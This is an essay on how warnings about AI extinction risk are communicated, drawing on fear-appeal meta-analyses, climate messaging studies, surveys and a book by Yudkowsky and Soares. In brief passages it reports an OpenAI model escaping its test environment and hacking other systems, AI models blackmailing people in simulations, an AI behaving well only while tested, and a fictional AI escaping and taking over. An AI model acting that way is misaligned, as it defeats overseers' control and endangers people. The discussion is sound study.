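The sentence also left out how AI could cause extinction. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI argued that such wording was bound to create alarm and that its writers should be more specific. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, some critics accused industry leaders of exaggerating the threat to look both powerful and responsible while they kept building the technology. The signatories could have answered that charge more easily if they had committed their companies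 to something. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start working out how to manage AI.

It is unclear whether the sentence changed many minds outside the field. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, calls it the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for extreme risks from AI. But the paper finds little strong evidence of a wider effect on the public, and its authors doubt that talking directly about extinction can build the civil society movement they want.

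### Crying wolf

Some people who shared the worry feared that the warnings had succeeded too early. In 2023, a writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. The scientists and politicians who had raised the alarm would look foolish, and fewer people would listen to them just as the danger approached. The writer therefore advised campaigners to say that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms, because those researchers would look right in the meantime.

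One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things, so people would see why the experts had been worried. The writer called this a strong counterargument. Others were less sure, because AI that is impressive, useful and apparently harmless could make people less worried.

By December 2026, AI had not caused a catastrophe on the scale the warnings described, but interest in the danger had not collapsed. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a later survey of 300 people. The researchers describe their method as rough and put little weight on the exact figure, but consider the rise robust. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within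 days. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. The trend was not smooth, since a similar warning by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic got only about a million views in February 2026, and view counts don't show how many people agreed.

The prediction has failed so far. But it assumed AI would advance slowly enough for people to relax, and from 2023 to 2026 AI mostly advanced faster than that. The prediction could still come true if progress stalls for a decade.

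The argument also applies unequally to the three texts. The one-sentence statement gives no date, so it is hard to prove wrong, and the letter is almost as hard. Yudkowsky gives no date either, but he describes the grief of parents whose daughter has just lost her first tooth and who think she will not get a chance to grow up. If she reaches adulthood safely, critics can quote that passage against him, although he would point out that he predicted what would happen once somebody built a superhuman AI, not when somebody would build one.

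### Technopanic

Other critics thought the alarm would do harm because people would believe it. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, accept that AI poses real threats but object to "extreme rhetoric", and their first example is Yudkowsky's op-ed. In their account, news outlets compete to publish ever more outlandish claims, which frighten policymakers into adopting strict rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Freethink, in the article on the AI panic quoted earlier, also describes strict AI bills following soon after the doomsday headlines of 2023. Even some people who take the danger seriously disliked the tone. Amodei later complained that some of the least sensible voices of that period had sounded like religion or science fiction.

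The first part of this account is plausible, and Vice's headline fits it well. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claim that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks are downplayed. That is hard to reconcile with the 27-country count, in which existential risk came far behind societal harms such as job losses. The claim may be truer of magazine covers and op-eds, which the count probably underrepresents.

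The link from rhetoric to rules is also weak in these three cases. The most extreme text drew laughter from the White House, and the letter drew a reference to a document that predated it. No government imposed either moratorium. Strict bills did follow, but so did deepfakes, chatbots in schools and a great deal of lobbying, and the order of events doesn't show how much the three texts contributed to the bills. A demand for airstrikes could well make a licensing law look moderate, but showing this would take evidence from legislators.

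Whether strict rules would be bad depends on how great the danger is, which an argument about rhetoric can't settle. If Yudkowsky is right, the rules would be justified even if they prevented some beneficial innovation, but if he is wrong, they could delay useful medicines for nothing. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list a reasonable warning sign, a tendency to ignore the downsides of the proposed measures. The op-ed is open to this criticism in one respect, because it says almost nothing about the benefits a halt would delay, apart from a possible exception for AI trained only on biology problems. But it explicitly mentions the risk of nuclear war, and few calls for a treaty are as open about the worst that could follow.

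The passages these critics quote from the op-ed are all about its remedy. They also list Hendrycks and Tegmark as examples of extreme rhetoric, but quote them only on the danger. The critics object to frightening descriptions of the danger, and object more strongly when a writer also proposes a remedy in proportion to it.

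## What research on health and climate messages says about fear and remedies

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals, mostly about health. In a typical experiment, some people read a frightening leaflet about smoking and others read a mild one, and the researchers then ask both groups whether they intend to quit. More recent experiments have used messages about climate change, or news stories with and without a solution. Few have used articles about AI, so most of the evidence on pairing a warning with a remedy comes from other subjects.

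Researchers have worried that fear can do harm since they began studying frightening messages. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, turn on the person delivering the message and reject the arguments, or forget what they heard or play it down. The laughter at the White House when a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction may have been a reaction of this kind, although people also laugh at predictions they don't believe.

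### The extended parallel process model

The best-known account of when fear helps is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, a reader makes two judgements, one after the other.

The reader first considers how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). A reader who thinks the threat is minor ignores the message, while one who thinks it is serious becomes afraid and goes on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to carry it out (self-efficacy).

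Frightened readers who believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out act against the danger, which Witte calls danger control. Readers who doubt either one see no way to reduce the danger, so they reduce their fear instead. Witte calls this fear control, and *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, minimisation and rejection of the message among its forms. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who text. A frightened driver who feels able to stop texting will do so, while one who doesn't may decide that they can text safely.

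The invented op-ed about self-designing AI illustrates how a message can provide one kind of efficacy without the other. Its vague ending, in which governments, companies and citizens must come together, gives readers nothing to do and no reason to think coming together would work. The ending about the Senate committee gives some readers a phone call to make, which almost anyone can manage, but they may well doubt that one call, or even the bill itself, would remove the danger.

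*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two predictions about messages that frighten people without telling them they can do something effective about the threat. The strong prediction is that such a message backfires, leaving people less willing to act than a milder message would, and the weak one is that it only works less well. A threat-only op-ed about AI would therefore do harm if the strong prediction is right, or do some good but less than it could if the weak one is right.

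### What the meta-analyses found

Several teams have combined the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. They usually report an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With a d of 0.3, which is fairly small, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

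Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people better than weak ones. Strong fear appeals combined with high-efficacy messages changed behaviour most, while those combined with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. This fits the model, but people who respond defensively don't necessarily do the opposite of what the message recommends. For example, a smoker might resent a leaflet and still smoke less because of it.

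Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter inclusion criteria. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and just six qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that communicators should use threats only when pilot studies show that the message raises efficacy, a rule that would exclude op-eds that present only a threat.

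Tannenbaum and colleagues included far more, with 248 samples and 27,372 people, and counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. The average effect of a fear appeal was 0.29. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reanalysed many of the same experiments to find out which kind of efficacy matters. The table shows the size of fear's effect with and without efficacy. In the last row, "with efficacy" means that the message said the remedy works.

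| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear with efficacy (d) | Effect of fear without efficacy (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments; behaviour only | 0.31 | no significant effect |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples; attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons; intentions and behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |

All three support including a remedy, and none found that fear without efficacy backfires on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues reject the prediction that it does, and report no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. They describe the review by Peters and colleagues as having found negative effects, but its main result was that threat made no significant difference to behaviour without high efficacy. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a threat-only message helps slightly or not at all.

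But averages can hide a backfire in particular cases. In one experiment on bulimia in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high. Each figure comes from only 22 people, though the pattern closely fits the model. In another small experiment, on exercise, fear worked best with no efficacy message. Results from samples this small can vary widely by chance.

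Part of the dispute probably also comes from researchers measuring different things. Intentions are easier to change than behaviour, and in about four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples the researchers measured the outcome on the same day. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. But only one of the 54 measured behaviour, and in that study the fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

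Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. Albarracín, who worked on both of the larger meta-analyses, has defended them, while Kok, Peters and Ruiter argued again in 2018 that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Their 2018 article drew at least seven published replies, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

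### Which kind of efficacy, and how much fear

Most of the comparison between messages with and without efficacy information is between different experiments, so the messages that included a remedy may also have been better in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked separately at 19 comparisons in which the same researchers had varied efficacy within one experiment. Among people who all read a frightening message, those who also got positive efficacy information scored about 0.8 higher on intentions and behaviour. This is a large effect, but some of the comparison groups read that the remedy was difficult or ineffective. Such messages would widen the gap, and AI campaigners are unlikely to write them.

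In Bigsby and Albarracín's main analysis, fear appeals worked clearly better when they said that the remedy works (response efficacy). Telling readers that they could carry it out (self-efficacy) made little difference (0.29 with and 0.31 without). They advise communicators to "always include positive response efficacy information", but are more cautious about self-efficacy, because only one of the 84 manuscripts they used had varied it on its own.

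If this holds for AI, campaigners need to persuade readers that a remedy such as a treaty would work, which the writer may privately doubt. That is much harder than telling readers how to phone a senator, as many campaigns already do. An op-ed could include a detailed list of things to do and still not convince readers that doing them would help, and that belief is the kind of efficacy with the best evidence behind it.

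Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate fear in the 21 samples that allowed it and found no difference (d = −0.05), though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24. Messages that used the word "death" did about as well as those that didn't. On this evidence, a writer gains or loses little by making an already frightening warning more frightening. A writer who believes that everyone will die also has a reason to say so apart from persuasion.

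### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is more like AI risk than smoking is, because nobody can prevent it alone. Fear appeals seem to be weak on this subject. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues' estimate for environmental and social subjects is higher, at 0.24, but very imprecise.

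Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, a "doom and gloom" message, presented facts about the effects of climate change in the style of alarming news coverage. Another asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation. A control group read a passage of literature.

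The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information about the climate, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which draws on the same project, explains that people could choose to search through numbers for particular combinations, and the more they did, the more trees were planted.

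The gloomy message increased willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other intervention. No intervention raised belief by more than 2.3%. None increased the effort people put into planting trees, and several, including the gloomy message, reduced it.

This result is weaker evidence that gloom paralyses people than it is often taken to be. In some analyses, writing a letter to the future also reduced tree planting. That isn't an especially gloomy exercise, so tiredness may be part of the explanation. More importantly, nobody read the same gloomy message with a solution attached. The experiment therefore shows that alarm can spread without producing effort, but not whether a remedy would have changed that.

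### Letters from two futures

Some writers on AI describe both a catastrophe and a wonderful future, hoping the contrast will move readers to choose. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, used a similar contrast for climate change. Their main analysis covers 1,654 American parents, who all read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some read a neutral report, and others read AI-written letters in the voice of someone living in 2050, either a stranger or the parent's own child.

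Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050, but they were no more willing than the control group to support a package of climate policies. The differences were at most 0.05 on a seven-point scale. The share who gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity was 3 or 4 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. Hearing from their own child rather than a stranger made no difference.

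The letters may even have made the good future seem less likely. Parents rated its likelihood 0.42 points lower after a letter from a stranger and 0.30 lower after one from their child, again on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that presenting contrasting outcomes in one message may undermine the hopeful one, but their experiment can't test this because the neutral report also contained both futures. Something about the letters themselves lowered the rating, perhaps their vividness or the oddness of a letter written as if from 2050.

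The result also calls for caution because the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and because they excluded people who didn't read about both futures. That left 659 people in the report group but only 480 in the group with letters from a child. If more people gave up on the letters, those who remained may have differed from the report readers to begin with. A better test for AI would have some people read only about the catastrophe, some only about the good future and some about both.

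### News stories with a solution

Solutions journalists hope their stories will leave readers better informed and less inclined to give up. Alexander Curry and Keith Hammonds tested this in a 2014 study for the Center for Media Engagement, a research centre at the University of Texas. They took articles on childhood trauma, homelessness and a lack of clothing among poor people in India, and made two versions of each. Both versions contained the same reporting on the problem, but one added a section on a response to it.

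Readers of the longer version felt more inspired, and more of them believed that effective responses existed and that they could contribute. They also said they were more likely to donate, get involved and share the article, but nobody checked whether they did.

The sample is a bigger problem. Of the 1,500 people who finished the survey, nearly half gave the wrong answer when asked whether the article had reported a solution, and Curry and Hammonds dropped them. People who had read the solution version were more likely to answer correctly, so the two remaining groups were no longer random. When the researchers put the dropped readers back in, only three effects remained. Readers of the solution version still felt more inspired, felt they had learned more, and believed more strongly that there were effective ways to address the problem. Their intentions to donate and get involved were no longer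 significantly higher. Nieman Lab's *Readers like stories about problems more when they also include possible solutions* (2014) pointed out that Hammonds was also chief operating officer of the Solutions Journalism Network, a partner in the study.

The network also paid for a follow-up to the 2014 study, in which 834 people read articles about the working poor. Solutions again raised optimism and self-efficacy, according to *Readers of solutions journalism stories spend more time on the article page*, but the Center for Media Engagement itself warned that the approach "is not a panacea". The experiments give good grounds for thinking that a solution improves how readers feel, but little evidence that it leads them to act. For AI, even the improvement in mood is uncertain, because these stories described responses that people had already tried.

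### When readers dislike the remedy

Research so far gives writers little reason to leave out a remedy. The strongest reason for doing so is solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed solution. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies of it, three on environmental science and one on crime.

In one experiment, people read the same forecast of global warming, paired with different policy responses. IFLScience reported that 22% of Republicans agreed the world would warm as much as forecast when the response was a tax or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market one, such as innovation in green technology. Whether a problem exists doesn't depend on the remedy proposed for it, but these readers seem to have judged the forecast by the remedy that came with it.

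Liberals showed the same pattern on crime that Republicans showed on climate. In the crime study, liberals were much more worried about violence by home intruders after reading that gun control would reduce it than after reading that gun control would make it worse, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). Duke Today (2014) added that larger samples would give a clearer picture, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

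Warnings about AI seem likely to provoke solution aversion. If the proposed remedy is a worldwide ban, a reader who distrusts international bodies has a motive to doubt that AI is dangerous, and so does an engineer whose job depends on training large models. Critics who objected to both Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal and his prediction may have been reasoning this way, although they may also have had good independent grounds for rejecting each. The small test of his op-ed gives some evidence against solution aversion, because its readers raised their estimates of extinction risk more than readers of any other item. But nobody in that test read the op-ed without its remedy, so the increase might have been larger if the remedy had been left out.

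Solution aversion is a second justification for Hendrycks's decision to leave remedies out of the one-sentence statement. A list of policies would have reduced the number of signatures, and it might also have made readers who disliked the policies less likely to believe the warning. Other writers could choose a remedy that their audience likes, such as liability law for readers who distrust regulators, but this works only if the remedy is adequate. A writer who thinks only a global halt would be enough has to choose between proposing a halt, which puts some readers off the whole warning, and proposing a remedy that the writer considers inadequate.

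### From vaccines to treaties

Almost all of this evidence is about dangers that have already harmed somebody. Decades of results support a leaflet's claim that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus, but nobody has ever used a treaty to stop a superhuman AI. Witte and Allen expect readers to rely on past experience and prior beliefs when a message doesn't say whether its remedy works. Readers have no such experience with AI, so they will probably judge a treaty by what they think of governments, technology companies or the person proposing it, which makes solution aversion more likely.

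The lack of a past case also affects how readers judge the threat. Many may decide that extinction by AI is far-fetched, and in Witte's model they then never consider the remedy. A writer would do better to explain to them why the danger is real than to add paragraphs about a treaty. By contrast, everyone had heard about COVID-19. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a more threatening article raised the perceived threat only slightly and did not raise people's intentions to protect themselves.

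The other large difference is that a single reader can do very little about AI. Someone who uses a condom or stops texting at the wheel cuts their own risk straight away, but phoning a senator leaves the caller in almost exactly as much danger as before. The call does have the advantages of being easy and needing to be made only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off actions as for repeated ones (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). But the call's efficacy depends on thousands of other people making the same call and on governments then acting, and the health experiments provide little evidence about that kind of efficacy.

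These studies also don't cover the few readers who could do a lot about the risk. About half the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's review consisted of people aged 18 to 22. A senator can introduce a bill, and the head of an AI laboratory can cancel a training run. An op-ed that leaves a student feeling helpless may therefore leave either of them with an obvious next step, even if the writer never mentions one.

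## An experiment with a fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article on AI risk

The experiments on health and climate messages don't show whether a warning about AI works better when it includes a remedy. Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford seems to be the most direct test of this so far. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI. The data are probably from the summer of 2023, a few months after the pause letter, Yudkowsky's op-ed and the one-sentence statement.

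Roniger wrote all three articles, to keep them fairly comparable. Each explains that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems may be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covers only the risks. The hopeful one highlights promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed one starts with fear and moves to hope, so it comes closest to what guides to op-ed writing recommend. But an op-ed usually calls for something that nobody has done yet, while an article about promising efforts may leave readers thinking that capable people are already dealing with the problem.

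### Four outcomes

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the fearful article gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, those shares correspond to about 27 people and 6 people. Readers of the fearful article were a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating.

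Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support for this. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance.

The third outcome was support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and the fearful article had the strongest effect on it. Fear raised support for a pause and hope lowered it. Hopeful readers may have thought the problem was already being solved and so seen less reason to stop the work. A writer who wants a pause therefore has some reason to be careful about including good news.

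People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to someone about AI risk in the next six months. These effects were fairly small. The mixed article did not rank first on any of the four outcomes, although it followed the usual advice most closely.

### Why the articles tied on regulation

To explain these results, Roniger used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an article's effect on an opinion comes from something else the article changes, such as the reader's fear. Fear, the belief that regulation would work, and the sense that the article was credible each made people more likely to support a regulator. The last two seem to account for at least part of the hopeful article's success. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which also limited how much it raised their perception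 of the risk.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce a tie. Suppose the fearful article gains three points of support by frightening readers but loses one because some of them don't believe it. The hopeful article gains one point by frightening readers and another by persuading them that regulation would work. Both end up two points ahead of the control group.

In the extended parallel process model, people act when they are afraid and believe in the remedy, so the mixed article should have done best. Perhaps its second half calmed the readers frightened by the first. The mediation results are weaker evidence than the comparison between articles, because Roniger could randomly assign articles but not emotions or beliefs. For example, someone who already wants a regulator may be quicker to believe that it would work.

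The remedy may have made a difference despite the tie. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, the gap between fear appeals with and without efficacy information was 0.22 standard deviations. An experiment with about 300 people per group would detect a gap of that size about three times in four, but would usually miss a gap half as large.

### One article of each kind

Roniger also used only one article for each emotion, a problem that a larger sample of readers would not have solved. Roniger agrees that the articles must have differed in other ways, and asked readers about their emotions partly for that reason. The articles may have differed in vividness, for example. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about harm from AI raised concern more when they had an identifiable victim than when they gave statistics, and the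 difference in vividness explained the effect. If the fearful article was more vivid than the hopeful one, some of the apparent effect of leaving out the remedy is really an effect of vividness.

Roniger also acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if none exists. The results on perceived risk are fairly safe from this objection because they were consistent across several measures, though the measures overlap. The small effects on reading and talking about AI are more doubtful.

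They are also only intentions, and people often fail to do what they say they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to people and try to change either their attitudes or their behaviour, which included signing real petitions and donating money. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no sign that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so the article that changes attitudes most may not be the one that leads most people to act. The study tested conversations, and articles may work differently.

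The experiment is also old by the standards of AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In the first, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second, the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Focus groups are small and the researchers changed other parts of the script too, but a fearful article may well be more credible now than it was in 2023.

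On the other hand, it may have fewer newcomers to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey at a Harvard talk in March 2026, nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, compared with none of the ten self-described experts.

### News items, before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory used real news items in its April 2023 survey, which included Yudkowsky's op-ed. The table adds the other five items to the two op-eds discussed earlier.

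| Item | Remedy in the headline | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk (percentage points) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky | shut it down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | pause | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | "How to stop AI going rogue" | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, White House video | none | about 8 | 0.7 |
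| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | none | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | none | about 4 | 0.9 |

The four items with a remedy in the headline did slightly better overall than the three without. That fits the view that a warning should come with a remedy, but a headline shows little about the rest of an item, and two of the three without came from Fox News. Only 55% and 62% of the people in those two groups trusted the channel, compared with more than 80% for the other outlets. The Observatory suggests that trust explains much of the difference. Comparing the two TIME op-eds avoids this problem because they share an outlet, and the one with a remedy in its headline raised the estimate much more. But its argument was also more famous and much more frightening, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

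The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that the same survey measured support for one remedy, a pause in AI training. On average, the share who said that laboratories should pause training for six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items, which both argued for one.

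Support also rose after Yudkowsky's op-ed, so its talk of airstrikes doesn't seem to have put readers off slowing AI down. But the question was about a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky demanded far more. Readers' stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause also rose, by 1.5 points out of 10. This doesn't show greater support, since an angry opponent might be just as determined to vote.

The survey had no control group, and its respondents were people who take online surveys for money. One critic pointed out that the platform's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that the Observatory had not adjusted for this. The Observatory replied that the changes were large enough for a small sample to detect. This addresses the worry about chance but not the skew, which even a large sample can have.

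The Observatory also did not check whether the changes lasted. In an early report on its results, it assumed that 15% to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last. The two Dutch newspapers that had published its op-eds claimed about 1.2 million readers. If all of them had read the op-eds, the assumption would imply 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion.

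The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly surveyed how many Americans name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. The share was 12% in April 2023. According to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it was 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, later in 2026. With 300 people in a survey, the last rise is larger than chance would usually produce. Roniger's control group therefore probably knew much less about the danger than a control group would today.

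### Benefits or risks

In May 2024, three researchers ran a larger experiment with 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read one of similar length on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered everyday subjects such as jobs, health care, public safety and schools. The risk article warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

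Participants answered on seven-point scales. The article about risks lowered their expectations of AI's effects on their lives by 0.80 points, while the one about benefits raised them by 0.40. The article about risks raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the one about benefits did not lower it. Many readers of the article about risks evidently became more pessimistic about AI without becoming much more convinced that regulation was important.

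Readers of the article about risks also became more inclined, by 0.22 points, to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. This could be a problem for a writer who proposes more safety research as the remedy. But the hopeful material in this experiment is a poor guide to the effect of pairing a warning with a remedy, because it was about what AI will do for people, whereas Roniger's hopeful article was about reducing the risks.

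Length may also matter. In an earlier experiment, people saw pictures and a single sentence warning that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% in that group and 58% among those who saw no such message.

### The "Doomsday" readers

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether readers react differently when a text describes AI as thinking or deciding. The wording made little difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all in one session, they also gave one group a packet they called "Doomsday". It contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. In this group, 97 readers passed a comprehension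 test.

The packet says that "immediate, proactive measures are needed" but never says which, so it resembles the invented op-ed with the vague ending. On five-point scales, its readers' view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85.

The second result suggests that a text about the danger can lower readers' belief in a remedy, in this case safety testing, even when it doesn't discuss that remedy at length. Readers may have learned a good reason to doubt the tests, rather than reacting defensively to fear, because the packet explains that an AI might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. A writer who describes this danger and then recommends testing will have to explain why the tests would still be worth having.

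Hou and colleagues found no clear change in worry about losing control of AI. But they asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. The earlier questions included whether people may rely too much on AI, and the later ones whether people may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI. The packet may therefore have increased the worry, with the harder questions hiding the increase.

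### A better test

None of these experiments kept the description of the danger the same and changed only what came after it. A better experiment would do that with at least four versions of each text: the danger alone, the danger with a vague call to act, the danger with a specific remedy, and the danger with the same remedy plus evidence that it could work. A fifth group would read something unrelated. The researchers could add neutral paragraphs to the shorter versions so that length didn't affect the result.

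The experiment would also need several texts by different writers, so that one unusually good article couldn't decide the outcome. It would help to include at least two remedies, such as a licensing law and a worldwide halt, because readers may reject a warning when they dislike the remedy. Roniger found that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but were less willing to regulate it, so the sample should include enough Republicans to study separately. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, which is another reason to separate vague remedies from specific ones. Message tests that compare one danger with another can't answer these questions.

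The main outcome should be something people do, such as signing a real petition or writing to a legislator, and the researchers should choose it before they see any data. A second survey a month later would show whether opinions had changed back.

All this would take many more people than Roniger had. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.11 between two versions requires about 1,300 readers for each, or 6,500 for all five groups. That is a lot for a master's student with one summer, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than twice as many.

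## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the case for stating the danger plainly

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which extends the argument of Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME op-ed. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The book became a New York Times best-seller. It follows MIRI's policy that people who expect AI to cause extinction should say exactly that to the public and politicians, even if a milder message looks safer.

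### A near-certain danger and a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They define superintelligence as an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they give no date but insist that somebody will build one eventually. Soares told Paul Wood in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* that someone born today is probably more likely to be killed by AI than to graduate from high school.

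Their reasoning starts from how companies make AI. Engineers grow a modern AI system by letting a training program adjust billions of numbers that nobody can read, rather than writing it line by line. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program defends its queen. But what it ends up wanting may not be what its makers intended, just as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans. They would be unable to stop it, as Yudkowsky had already argued in the op-ed. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

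The book proposes an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. An international authority would monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and publishing research into more powerful AI techniques would be illegal. As a last resort, governments would bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even if it belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. The eight-chip threshold is more specific than the op-ed, which never said how large a training run had to be to fall under the ban. It is also very strict, since the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

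Governments would have to do nearly all of this, but MIRI also asks readers to contact their representatives and pledge to march in Washington. The book gives much more space to the danger than to the remedy. The treaty comes only after 11 chapters on how AI could kill everyone and why other people's plans for making it safe would fail.

### What reviewers made of the remedy

Marcus reports in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that Max Tegmark called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the most important book of the decade, and that The New York Times likened it to Scientology. Several reviewers said very little about the treaty.

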